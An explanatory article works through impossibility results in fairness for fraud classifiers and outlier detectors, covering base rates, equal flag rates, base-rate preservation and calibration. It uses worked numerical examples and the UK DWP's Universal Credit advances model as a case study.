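# Impossibility results on base rates, equal flag rates and better-than-random detection in classifiers and outlier detectors

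## Groups, base rates and the measures of a detector

A detector is a procedure that picks out members of a population as likely to have a property that is rare and costly to check. It might flag benefit claims as false, bank cards as stolen or accounts as fake. People commonly want three things from a detector. The cases it flags should contain more of the sought property than a random sample would. It should flag every group (young and old, say, or citizens and foreigners) at the same rate. And the property should be as common among a group's flagged members as in the whole group, so that if 5% of a group's members commit fraud, 5% of its flagged members are fraudsters. Impossibility results are proofs that certain sets of such demands cannot all be met at once, in most cases because the property is more common in one group than in another. The best-known ones grew out of a dispute over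 COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, but the arithmetic applies to anything that flags people.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. A model scores requests for fraud risk before payment, and a member of staff reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay it. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the reviewer does not see the risk rating, and the department mixes in control cases so that a referral alone does not suggest guilt.

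Fraud is rare here, as is the property being sought in most uses of detectors. DWP estimates fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million. A ministerial answer of 22 October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), put fraud across all benefits at 2.2%. The same answer denied that any AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model sends requests to a decision maker, which is a different step. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, again with staff making every decision.

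### Scores, flags and missing labels

The advances model is a supervised classifier. Its developers trained it on past requests and their outcomes, and it learned which features of a claim tend to go with fraud. Its public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists its output as a probability that the advance is fraudulent and its task as sorting requests into high risk or not. The probability is a score, a number attached to every case. Comparing that score with a threshold produces a flag, a yes or no.

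Budget often determines the threshold. An office that can audit 1,000 files flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the detector catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and usually a smaller share of its flags are correct. Most of the measures below describe flags at a single threshold, so they change when the threshold moves.

An outlier detector has no outcomes to learn from. It scores each case by how unusual its description is, for instance by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and flags the cases with the highest scores. These scores only rank the cases and are not probabilities, and the user has to assume that unusual cases are risky. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) mentions analysts who check suspicious financial claims and trust-and-safety staff who police accounts on social networks.

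Without labels, an outlier detector can't be trained to score fraud rather than mere oddity, and members of a small group can look odd just because few others resemble them. After training, nobody can calculate what share of its flags are right, because nobody knows which cases are fraud. In the notation of Shekhar and colleagues, every case has a true label Y, equal to 1 if it has the property and 0 if not, but Y is unobserved. The definitions of the measures still apply, but the data needed to calculate them is missing.

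Labels in supervised systems may also be unreliable. DWP counts a referral as correct when a reviewer refuses payment, so the label records a judgement about fraud rather than fraud itself. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) describes a worse case, in which police stop black people more often than white people, all else equal. A dataset that uses arrests as a stand-in for crime will then overstate the risk of the black population. The theorems assume that Y is the true outcome, which the labels in a given dataset may not record.

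### From four counts to every measure

An example population has 10,000 people in two groups. Group A has 8,000 members, of whom 5%, or 400, have the property. Group B has 2,000 members, of whom 10%, or 200, have it. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The base rate of the whole population, called its prevalence, is 600 in 10,000, or 6%. It is closer to A's base rate than to B's because A is four times as large.

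Suppose that, in each group, a detector flags 10% of all people and 60% of those who have the property. A confusion matrix for each group shows how many people with and without the property are flagged and how many are not.

| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | A, total | B, flagged | B, not flagged | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property (Y = 1) | 240 | 160 | 400 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
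| Does not (Y = 0) | 560 | 7,040 | 7,600 | 80 | 1,720 | 1,800 |
| Total | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

People with Y = 1 are positives, which in this field means they have the unfavorable outcome. The 240 and the 120 are true positives, the positives that the detector flags. The 560 and the 80 are false positives, people it flags wrongly. The 160 and the 80 are false negatives, the positives it misses, and everyone else is a true negative. Each measure is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by a total.

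| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positives ÷ members | 400/8,000 = 5% | 200/2,000 = 10% | 6% |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ members | 800/8,000 = 10% | 200/2,000 = 10% | 10% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ flagged | 240/800 = 30% | 120/200 = 60% | 36% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ positives | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% | 60% |
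| False positive rate | false positives ÷ negatives | 560/7,600 = 7.4% | 80/1,800 = 4.4% | 6.8% |

Precision and the true positive rate have the same numerator, the number of fraudulent files flagged, and people often confuse them. Precision is the share of flagged files that are fraudulent, while the true positive rate is the share of fraudulent files that are flagged. In group B both are 60%, because there are as many flagged files as fraudulent ones. Group A has twice as many flagged files as fraudulent ones, so its precision is half its true positive rate.

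Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field, and the sources here also use different names for the same measure. DWP's statisticians call the flag rate the "predicted positive rate" and precision the "true discovery rate". Shekhar and colleagues also call precision the detection rate, and other sources call it the positive predictive value.

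One equation ties four of the five measures together. Write O = 1 for a flag, and ask what share of a group's members are both flagged and positive. There are two ways to get there. Start from the flagged members and keep those who are positive, or start from the positives and keep those with a flag:

P(Y=1 | O=1, group) × P(O=1 | group) = P(O=1 | Y=1, group) × P(Y=1 | group)

In words, precision times flag rate equals true positive rate times base rate. In group A, a precision of 30% times a flag rate of 10% is 3%, and so is a true positive rate of 60% times a base rate of 5%. In group B, both products are 6%. The equation is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by the flag rate, and it holds for every detector, in each group and in the whole population. Any three of the quantities therefore determine the fourth.

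Every flagged item is either a positive or a negative, so the flag rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of negatives. For group A, that is 3% plus 7%, or 10%.

Rearranging the first equation shows that precision divided by the base rate equals the true positive rate divided by the flag rate, a ratio useful for judging a detector. In the example, with both groups combined, 36% / 6% and 60% / 10% both equal 6, so a flagged person is six times as likely to be a positive as a person drawn at random. A random sample of 1,000 people, 800 from A and 200 from B, would contain 60 positives on average, while the 1,000 people the detector flags include 360. As a minimum standard, Shekhar and colleagues require precision strictly above the base rate, which is what better-than-random detection means. This standard is low, but nobody can check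 whether an outlier detector meets it without labels.

DWP publishes a ratio of this type. Fraud was 2.9 times as common among the requests that its model marked as high risk as in a random sample, which the department built by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". The phrase presumably means that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half the sample were high-risk requests. The sample would then have the same mix as all requests, and 2.9 would be a fair estimate of precision divided by prevalence. By the equation, the model's true positive rate is then 2.9 times its flag rate, so a model that flagged 10% of requests would catch 29% of the fraud. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot calculate its true positive rate. They can still conclude that it flags at most about a third of requests, because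 no true positive rate exceeds 100%.

The department also reports that the model flagged requests from people who are not UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Reviewers refused the flagged requests about equally often (a ratio of 0.97, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1), so a non-UK national's request was about 2.2 times as likely to be both flagged and refused. By the equation, 2.2 is the ratio between the two groups' values of true positive rate times base rate. There may have been more fraud among non-UK nationals' requests, or the model may have been better at finding it there, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Applicants aged 55 to 65 fared worse on both measures, with 2.80 times the flag rate and 0.58 times the precision of those aged 35 to 44.

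Rates estimated for small groups call for caution. The running example treats its 10,000 people as the whole population, so its rates are exact. If they were a sample, group B's precision of 60% would rest on 200 flags and have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 20 flags, the standard error would be about 11 points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that, because of this sampling error, audits that compare single estimates with a fixed cut-off raise false alarms in small groups. DWP's most startling figure, a flag rate 49 times the comparator's for people aged 66 and over, comes from 0.1% of its observations.

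### Three families of fairness condition

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and most belong to one of three families.

Independence requires that the output not depend on group. For a yes-or-no flag, this means equal flag rates, also called statistical parity. It protects a group from bearing more than its share of audits, whatever the reason for them. The running example satisfies it because group B makes up 20% of the population and receives 20% of the flags. Flagging people at random also satisfies it, which is why Shekhar and colleagues consider parity insufficient by itself.

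Separation requires that the output not depend on group among people with the same true label. For flags, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, known together as equalized odds, so innocent people face the same risk of being flagged whichever group they belong to. Equal opportunity, also called group fidelity in the outlier-detection literature, requires only equal true positive rates. The example meets equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, but fails separation because an innocent member of A has a 7.4% chance of being flagged and an innocent member of B has a 4.4% chance. Both groups are flagged at the same rate, but more of the flags in B fall on positives.

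Sufficiency requires that the true label not depend on group among people with the same output. For flags, this means equal precision, or predictive parity, and an equal share of positives among unflagged people. An auditor can then give a flag the same weight regardless of the person's group. A closely related condition for scores is calibration within groups, which requires that a fraction s of the people in each group who receive score s be positives. The example fails sufficiency badly, since 60% of flagged people in group B are positives but only 30% in group A, and among unflagged people the shares are 4.4% in B and 2.2% in A.

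Morgenstern and Roth offer a rule of thumb for choosing between separation and sufficiency. Equal error rates (separation) are the natural requirement when the system itself makes the decision, because its mistakes then do the harm. If it only informs a person who decides, its output should be equally informative about both groups (sufficiency). The advances model partly fits both cases. A person makes every decision, but the referral itself does some harm, because an honest claimant whom the model flags waits a median of one day for money that others get the same day.

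DWP's own test belongs to none of the three families. It compares the ratio of flag rates with the ratio of precisions and treats movement in the same direction as a good sign, reasoning that the model then flags a group in line with the fraud in it. But precision is the base rate multiplied by true positive rate over flag rate, so it can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with a group's level of fraud. The test is also loose. The model flagged couples' requests at 0.83 times the rate for single claimants, and those flags were right only 0.24 times as often. The department recorded this result as consistent because both ratios are below 1, although it fails predictive parity by a wide margin. DWP's statisticians concede in the same document that it is "currently unknown" whether an effective fraud model could always keep the two ratios identical.

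## Why a useful detector with equal flag rates cannot preserve base rates

DWP's statisticians did not establish which combinations of flag rate and precision a working fraud model can have. Shekhar and colleagues used arithmetic alone to rule one out, proving that no detector can do better than random selection, flag every group at the same rate and also keep each group's base rate unchanged among the people it flags. Their proof assumes nothing about how the detector works, so it applies to supervised classifiers and human inspectors as well as outlier detectors.

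### Five requirements for a fair outlier detector

Before designing a detector, Shekhar and colleagues listed five properties that an ideal one would have, which they call desiderata:

1. Detection effectiveness. Precision in the whole population is strictly above prevalence: P(Y=1 | O=1) > P(Y=1).
2. Treatment parity. For a person with given features, the chance of a flag is the same whichever group the person belongs to.
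3. Statistical parity. All groups have the same flag rate.
4. Group fidelity, or equal opportunity. All groups have the same true positive rate.
5. Base-rate preservation. In each group, precision equals the base rate: P(Y=1 | O=1, group) = P(Y=1 | group).

Detection effectiveness is a criterion of usefulness rather than fairness. An agency whose detector fails it would do at least as well by drawing names at random. Treatment parity means hiding the group from the detector when it makes a decision. Shekhar and colleagues do not think this is enough, because other features, such as a zip code, can reveal the group. They defend statistical parity by appealing to luck egalitarianism, a family of theories on which justice should offset disadvantages that people did not choose.

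Equal flag rates still allow what Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". In the running example, a lazy detector might flag 200 members of group B, including 120 positives, and then flag 800 members of group A at random, including about 40 positives. Both flag rates are 10%, but the true positive rate is 60% in B and about 10% in A, so group fidelity excludes this detector.

Shekhar and colleagues wanted the flagged cases to preserve the true base rates because auditors check those cases, and their findings often become the labelled examples used to train a supervised detector. If 30% of the flagged members of group A are fraudsters, a careless analyst could conclude that 30% of group A commits fraud, and a model trained on those cases could learn the same error.

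Treatment parity and statistical parity do not involve the true label Y, so the designer of an outlier detector can enforce them directly. For detection effectiveness, Shekhar and colleagues rely on domain experts to choose features that indicate risk. For group fidelity, their FairOD algorithm uses a substitute that needs no labels. They gave up base-rate preservation, partly because labels were missing, but the conflict they prove in Claim 1 would remain even if every true label were known.

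### Claim 1 and its proof

According to Claim 1, if a detector is better than random and flags all groups at the same rate, then its precision exceeds the base rate in at least one group. The detector therefore does not preserve that group's base rate.

The proof starts from the law of total probability. The detector's overall precision is an average of the groups' precisions, weighted by each group's share of the flags:

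P(Y=1 | O=1) = P(A | O=1) × P(Y=1 | O=1, A) + P(B | O=1) × P(Y=1 | O=1, B)

Equal flag rates determine the weights. By Bayes' rule, A's share of the flags is

P(A | O=1) = P(O=1 | A) × P(A) / P(O=1)

If A and B have the same flag rate, the whole population has that rate too. P(O=1 | A) and P(O=1) then cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(A | O=1) = P(A). The same holds for B.

Prevalence is an average of the groups' base rates, also weighted by population share:

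P(Y=1) = P(A) × P(Y=1 | A) + P(B) × P(Y=1 | B)

Because the weights are now the same in both averages, subtracting prevalence from precision gives

P(Y=1 | O=1) − P(Y=1) = P(A) × (precision in A − base rate in A) + P(B) × (precision in B − base rate in B)

The left side is positive because the detector is better than random. The weights cannot be negative, so at least one of the brackets must be positive, which proves the claim. More groups add more terms on the right without changing the argument.

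In the running example, precision is 30% in A and 60% in B, so the right side is 80% of 25 points plus 20% of 50 points, which equals 30 points. The left side is 36% minus 6%, which also equals 30 points.

The equation also sets a minimum size for the violation. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so in some group precision must exceed the base rate by at least as much as overall precision exceeds prevalence. A detector can therefore come close to preserving base rates only if it barely beats chance.

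Claim 1 guarantees a violation in at least one group, but not in every group. The lazy detector, for example, has a precision of 60% in B but only 5% in A, which is A's base rate. It is still better than random, since its 1,000 flags include 160 positives and a random sample of that size would contain about 60.

### Where better-than-random precision comes from

The proof assumes equal flag rates from the start. Without that assumption, the difference between precision and prevalence has two parts, each a sum over the groups:

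precision − prevalence = within-group part + between-group part

within-group part = sum of: share of flags × (precision in the group − base rate of the group)

between-group part = sum of: (share of flags − share of population) × base rate of the group

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this. The product of a group's share of flags and its base rate appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This leaves overall precision minus prevalence.

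The within-group part measures how well the detector picks out positives among members of the same group. The between-group part measures what the detector gains by flagging groups with higher base rates at higher rates, and it is negative if groups with lower base rates are flagged at higher rates instead. This split follows from the law of total covariance. Precision minus prevalence is the covariance of flag and label, divided by the overall flag rate. The law splits that covariance into the average covariance within groups and the covariance between the groups' flag rates and their base rates.

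Base-rate preservation makes every bracketed term in the within-group part zero. Statistical parity makes each group's share of the flags equal to its share of the population, so the between-group part is also zero. A detector that satisfies both conditions therefore has precision equal to prevalence, the same as random selection.

Unlike most conflicts between fairness conditions, this one remains when the groups' base rates are equal. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, point out that equal base rates make any combination of the seven common fairness measures they study possible. Base-rate preservation is not among the seven, and equal base rates make its conflict with detection worse. If both groups had a base rate of 6%, shifting flags between them would not raise precision, so a detector that preserved base rates would have a precision of 6% whatever its flag rates.

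Within each group, preserving the base rate also requires the detector to flag guilty and innocent members at the same rate. Precision times flag rate always equals true positive rate times base rate. If precision equals the base rate, the two cancel, so the true positive rate equals the flag rate. The flag rate is a weighted average of the true and false positive rates, so the false positive rate must equal it too.

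If the flag rate in group A is 10%, for instance, a detector that preserved the base rate would flag 40 of the 400 positives and 760 of the 7,600 negatives. The property would be equally common among flagged members (40 in 800) and unflagged members (360 in 7,200), so someone who already knows that a person belongs to A would learn nothing about that person's risk from the flag. Any criterion unrelated to the property, such as the day of the month on which a person was born, has the same effect as a lottery.

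### Any two of the three conditions

Any two of detection effectiveness, statistical parity and base-rate preservation can hold together, but all three cannot. The table shows one way to satisfy each pair when an office can audit 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the running example. The numbers of positives are averages where the office selects at random.

| | Preservation and parity | Preservation and detection | Parity and detection |
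|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in A | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Flags in B | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Positives found in A | 40 | 25 | 240 |
| Positives found in B | 20 | 50 | 120 |
| Precision in A (base rate 5%) | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Precision in B (base rate 10%) | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall precision (prevalence 6%) | 6% | 7.5% | 36% |
| Within-group part | 0 | 0 | 30 points |
| Between-group part | 0 | 1.5 points | 0 |

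If a detector has equal flag rates and preserves base rates, its results match those of a lottery over the whole population. The office finds 60 positives, as many as it would expect from selecting people at random, which is a good way to run a survey but doesn't require a detector.

A detector that preserves base rates and still does better than random is profiling by group. The office draws 500 names at random from each group, so it samples B at four times the rate of A (25% against 6.25%). It finds 75 positives, where a lottery over the whole population would have found 60, but it also audits 450 innocent members of B instead of 180. Treatment parity forbids the office to select by group directly, but a detector could do nearly the same using a postcode that indicates a person's group and is otherwise unrelated to fraud.

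The gains from profiling are also limited. If the office used all 1,000 audits on B, it would check half the group and find 100 positives, a precision of 10%. No detector that preserves base rates can exceed that precision, because its overall precision is an average of the groups' base rates, and B's 10% is the highest.

The detector from the start of the example has both parity and better-than-random detection. It finds 360 positives, and all of its advantage over chance comes from distinguishing positives from negatives within each group. Its precision is far above the base rate in both groups, so it violates preservation about as much as a detector that finds 60% of the positives can.

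However, the size of the violation depends on the budget. With the same true positive rate but 2,000 flags in the same proportions, precision would be 15% in A and 30% in B. Auditing more innocent people therefore brings a detector closer to preserving base rates.

### Whether preservation was a reasonable demand

Taken literally, base-rate preservation is an unreasonable requirement for a detector. People use detectors so that the flagged members of a group will have the property at a different rate from the other members, and preservation requires the two rates to be equal. Parity contributes little to the conflict. Dropping it raises the best possible precision under preservation from 6% to only 10%, while an ordinary detector with equal flag rates reaches 36%. When the property is rare in every group, preservation is nearly incompatible with useful detection even without parity, which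 removes only the small advantage available from profiling.

The worry behind the condition is more reasonable. Suppose an office audits only flagged people and finds fraud in 30% of its cases from group A and 60% of its cases from group B. Without other information, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the groups' actual fraud rates and how much from the detector's accuracy in each group. Making the flagged cases representative would solve this problem, but the detector would then be no better than random selection. Auditing a separate random sample would also solve it, and the office could keep a useful detector.

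The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) takes that approach. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, chosen by stratified random sampling, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Other audits target returns that a risk model rates as likely to need a significant correction. The IRS trains this model on the random audits and keeps the results of the targeted ones out of both the training data and the estimate, so the targeted audits don't need to be representative.

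Random audits cost money and burden people who have paid what they owe, so Henderson and colleagues tested ways to use one set of audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid overall. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates. Another method gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighted each result by the inverse of that chance, so that a return with a one-in-ten chance counted as ten returns. This removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. It works only if every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A detector that flags everyone above a threshold never selects anyone below it, and weighting the flagged cases cannot correct for that.

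Preserving base rates therefore requires the flagged cases to be a random sample. An office could instead draw such a sample separately or select cases for audit with known probabilities. However, some users may not need the true base rates. A researcher might want to know only whether fraud is twice as common in B as in A, and a weaker condition that still allows useful detection is enough for that.

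### Preserving the ratio of base rates

Shekhar and colleagues propose this weaker condition themselves. Ratio preservation requires the groups' precisions to stand in the same proportion as their base rates:

precision in A / precision in B = base rate of A / base rate of B

The running example preserves the ratio, since 30% is to 60% as 5% is to 10%. According to Claim 2, if a detector is better than random, flags all groups at the same rate and preserves this ratio, its precision is above the base rate in every group, whereas Claim 1 guarantees this for only one group.

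The proof begins with group A, whose precision is above its base rate by Claim 1. If precision in group B were at or below B's base rate, the ratio of B's precision to A's would be smaller than the ratio of B's base rate to A's. That contradicts ratio preservation, so B's precision must also be above its base rate.

A shorter proof also gives the size of the overestimate. Rearranging the condition shows that precision divided by the base rate is the same number in both groups. Call this number K, so that each group's precision is K times its base rate. Under parity, overall precision is the average of the groups' precisions weighted by population share, so

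P(Y=1 | O=1) = P(A) × K × P(Y=1 | A) + P(B) × K × P(Y=1 | B) = K × P(Y=1)

Since the detector is better than random, K is greater than 1, and every group's precision is above its base rate by the same factor. That factor is overall precision divided by prevalence, or 36% / 6% = 6 in the example. (The proof assumes that no group has a base rate of zero.)

Claim 2 also needs parity. The profiling office, which drew 500 names at random from each group, satisfies ratio preservation with K equal to 1. Its overall precision of 7.5% is better than random, but its precision within each group is no higher than that group's base rate.

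Ratio preservation also limits precision in the groups with lower base rates. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so if the base rate in B is 10%, K (precision divided by base rate) can be at most 10. Precision in A, where the base rate is 5%, can then be at most 50%, however good the detector is.

### The same condition as equal opportunity

Under equal flag rates, ratio preservation turns out to be group fidelity in another form. This follows from the identity that links the measures in every group:

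precision / base rate = true positive rate / flag rate

Ratio preservation means that the left side is the same in all groups. Under parity, all groups have the same flag rate, so the right side is the same in all groups exactly when their true positive rates are equal. Given parity, ratio preservation is therefore equivalent to equal opportunity. In the example, the left side is 30% / 5% = 6 in A and 60% / 10% = 6 in B, and the right side is 60% / 10% = 6 in both.

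Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) use the same identity in *Fairness Metrics* to calculate how far apart the precisions must be. When flag rates and true positive rates are equal, the difference in precision is the true positive rate times the difference in base rates, divided by the flag rate. In the example, this is 60% × 5 points / 10%, or 30 points. A detector with the same true positive rate but a lower flag rate would have a larger gap.

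Because of this equivalence, a detector that achieves Shekhar and colleagues' third and fourth requirements, statistical parity and group fidelity, also preserves the ratio. They treat ratio preservation as a further condition that they cannot enforce without labels, and they leave base-rate preservation out of their final problem. Enforcing ratio preservation separately would add nothing for such a detector. If the detector is also better than random, Claim 2 applies, and the base rate among its flagged cases is higher than the true base rate in every group.

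Shekhar and colleagues' third and fourth requirements are compatible, although they warn in the same list that statistical parity and separation are mutually exclusive. Group fidelity is only the half of separation that concerns positives, and Defrance and De Bie prove that it is compatible with parity. They count a combination of conditions as possible only if it allows a range of confusion matrices and of unequal base rates, which excludes solutions that work only for one special set of numbers. In their derivation, the share of each group's members who are true positives must be proportional to the group's base rate. In the example, those shares are 3% in A (240 of 8,000) and 6% in B (120 of 2,000). Adding equal false positive rates gives full separation, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives that parity and full separation with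 unequal base rates leave only random selection.

Equal opportunity also partly addresses the original worry about distorted training data. If the detector finds the same share of the positives in every group, the positives it finds have the same group mix as all positives. In the example, members of A make up two-thirds of the positives found (240 of 360) and two-thirds of all positives (400 of 600). An analyst who compares the groups' precisions would correctly conclude that fraud is twice as common in B, but would overestimate both rates by a factor of six.

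One random sample of the whole population would be enough to correct the rates. If it put prevalence at 6%, the analyst could divide the overall precision of 36% by 6% to get the factor of 6, then divide each group's precision by 6 to recover base rates of 5% and 10%. This would work even if the sample were too small to give a reliable estimate for B alone.

However, this correction works only if the true positive rates are equal, and auditors cannot check that from flagged cases alone. The lazy detector's precision is 5% for A, 60% for B and 16% overall. The same calculation would divide both groups' precisions by 16/6, giving base rates of 1.9% for A and 22.5% for B. B would then appear twelve times as prone to fraud as A, when the true ratio is two.

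Even where ratio preservation holds, the fairness of unequal precision is debatable. In the example, 70% of flagged members of A are innocent, compared with 40% of flagged members of B. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people and removed some of the true outliers from one of them. All four detectors they tested, including FairOD, had lower precision in the group with fewer outliers, and Ding and colleagues counted this as unfair. Their ideal is equal precision, although Akoglu had also worked on the earlier list of requirements.

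Ding and colleagues also changed the standard for flag rates. Where base rates differ, they compare the ratio of the flag rates with the ratio of the base rates instead of expecting equal flag rates. They argue that penalising groups at different rates could be appropriate when there is good evidence that their base rates differ. In the example, B's flag rate would then be twice A's, so about 667 of the 1,000 flags would be in A and 333 in B. If the detector still found 240 positives in A and 120 in B, precision would be 36% in both groups and the true positive rates would still be equal, but 16.7% of B would face an audit, against 8.3% of A.

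## Calibrated risk scores and equal average scores

Claim 1 concerns the people a detector flags, and a useful flag has to raise the base rate among them. A risk score avoids that conflict because everyone gets one, so scores can separate risky people from safe ones and still average to the right base rate in every group. But *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that if two groups have different base rates and a score is accurate as a probability in each, then average scores must differ between the groups' innocent members, their guilty members, or both. The only exception is a score that makes no mistakes.

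### Feature vectors, bins and scores

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has a feature vector σ, which contains all the information the scoring procedure has about that person. For a benefit claim, it might hold the claimant's age, the amount requested and the date of the last claim. The procedure cannot distinguish between people who share a feature vector, although some may be positives and others negatives. The fraction of people with feature vector σ who are positives is p_σ. The model assumes that the procedure has the exact value of every p_σ. No real developer knows these values exactly, but the assumption strengthens the result, because whatever is impossible with exact values is also impossible with estimates.

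The groups can differ in how common each feature vector is, but p_σ is the same for both. Someone who knows a person's features therefore learns nothing more about risk from the person's group. (This looks like a real restriction, but a simple trick removes it, as explained below.)

A risk assignment sorts people into bins by their features and gives each bin a score, which serves as the probability that a person in the bin is a positive. It may split people with the same features among several bins at random. A yes-or-no detector is the special case with two bins.

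Suppose that, in the running example, where the base rates are 5% in A and 10% in B, a procedure puts 1,500 people in a bin with a score of 0.4 and everyone else in a bin with a score of 0:

| | A, score 0.4 | A, score 0 | B, score 0.4 | B, score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 400 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Negatives | 600 | 7,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

By most standards this is an excellent score. It clears 8,500 people without missing a single positive.

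### Calibration and the two balance conditions

Calibration within groups requires each bin's score to equal the share of positives among each group's members in that bin. The example meets this condition, since 400 of 1,000 and 200 of 500 are both 40%, and nobody with a score of 0 is a positive. Calibration removes a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. An official would have such a reason if they knew that a score of 0.4 meant a 50% risk in one group and a 30% risk in the other.

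Balance for the negative class requires negatives to have the same average score in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues defend it by arguing that innocent people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores.

Balance for the positive class requires positives in each group to have the same average score. If one group's fraudsters receive lower scores on average than the other's, they get more lenient treatment for the same conduct. The condition also makes sense where a high score is an advantage. In online advertising, one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, women who want to see a given advertisement should get the same average score as men who want to see it.

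In the table, every positive in either group scores 0.4, so the positive class is balanced. The negative class is unbalanced because the average score of negatives is 600 × 0.4 / 7,600, or about 0.032, in A and 300 × 0.4 / 1,800, or about 0.067, in B. Negatives in B score more than twice as high on average as negatives in A, although a given score corresponds to the same probability of being positive in both groups.

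Both balance conditions require only that average scores match across the two groups. Separation is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, both among negatives and among positives. A proof that rules out balance therefore also rules out separation.

### Theorem 1.1 and its proof

According to Theorem 1.1, if a risk assignment satisfies calibration within groups and both balance conditions, then either the features allow perfect prediction (every p_σ is 0 or 1) or the two groups have equal base rates.

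All three conditions can hold if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, the procedure gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. With equal base rates, it can put everyone in one bin and use the common base rate as the score, which is fair by all three conditions but doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives.

The proof adds up the scores bin by bin. If a bin has score v and contains n members of a group, their scores add up to v × n. Calibration means that v × n of them are positives, so their total score equals the number of positives among them. The same is then true of the whole group, and dividing both totals by the group's size shows that its average score equals its base rate, p. (If the rule assigns people at random, these are expected numbers.) In group A, for example, 1,000 scores of 0.4 add up to 400,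 which is the number of positives, and dividing by the group's 8,000 members gives 5%.

Now let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Negatives make up a share 1 − p of the group and positives a share p, so the group's average score is (1 − p)x + py. Since this average equals the base rate,

(1 − p)x + py = p

The balance conditions require x to be the same number in both groups, and likewise y. One pair of values must then satisfy an equation for each group:

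A: 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.05

B: 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

Solving each equation for x gives x = (1 − y)/19 in A and x = (1 − y)/9 in B. Both can hold only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. For any base rates, the equation becomes

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is a positive, and different base rates give different odds. On a graph with x and y as axes, each group's equation is a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1. Lines for different base rates have different slopes, so they meet only at that point.

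It remains to show that these averages imply perfect prediction. Calibrated scores are proportions, so they lie between 0 and 1. Positives can therefore average 1 only if they all score 1, and negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0. If positives and negatives shared a feature vector, the rule would send both to the same bins in the same proportions, and some negatives would score 1 as well. No such feature vector can exist, so every p_σ is 0 or 1, which completes the proof. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the argument establishes slightly more than the theorem states, because it shows that the score itself must be perfect as well as that the features allow perfect prediction.

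### Where the missing score goes

The equation for x also explains why negatives in the two groups have different average scores. In a calibrated score, each group's scores must add up to its number of positives, so any shortfall among positives is matched by scores above zero among negatives. In the example, A's 400 positives average 0.4 instead of 1, a total shortfall of 240, which is spread over 7,600 negatives. B's 200 positives have a total shortfall of 120, spread over only 1,800 negatives. B's negatives therefore have a higher average score, because there are fewer of them for each positive.

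A more accurate score reduces the difference between the two groups' average scores for negatives, but not the ratio. If positives averaged 0.9 in both groups, negatives would average about 0.005 in A and 0.011 in B. The difference would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 0.6, but negatives in B would still score about 2.1 times as high on average as negatives in A, because 2.1 is the ratio of the two groups' odds of being positive.

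A developer can choose which condition to break. The table shows one set of average scores for each choice.

| Condition given up | Negatives, A | Negatives, B | Positives, A | Positives, B | Everyone, A | Everyone, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance for the negative class | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Balance for the positive class | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
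| Calibration within groups | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 0.076 |

A calibrated score can give innocent people in both groups the same average only if it is much better at recognising fraud in B than in A (0.73 against 0.43). Whether a procedure can do that depends on the features. Equalising the averages by giving up calibration instead makes A look riskier and B look safer than they are.

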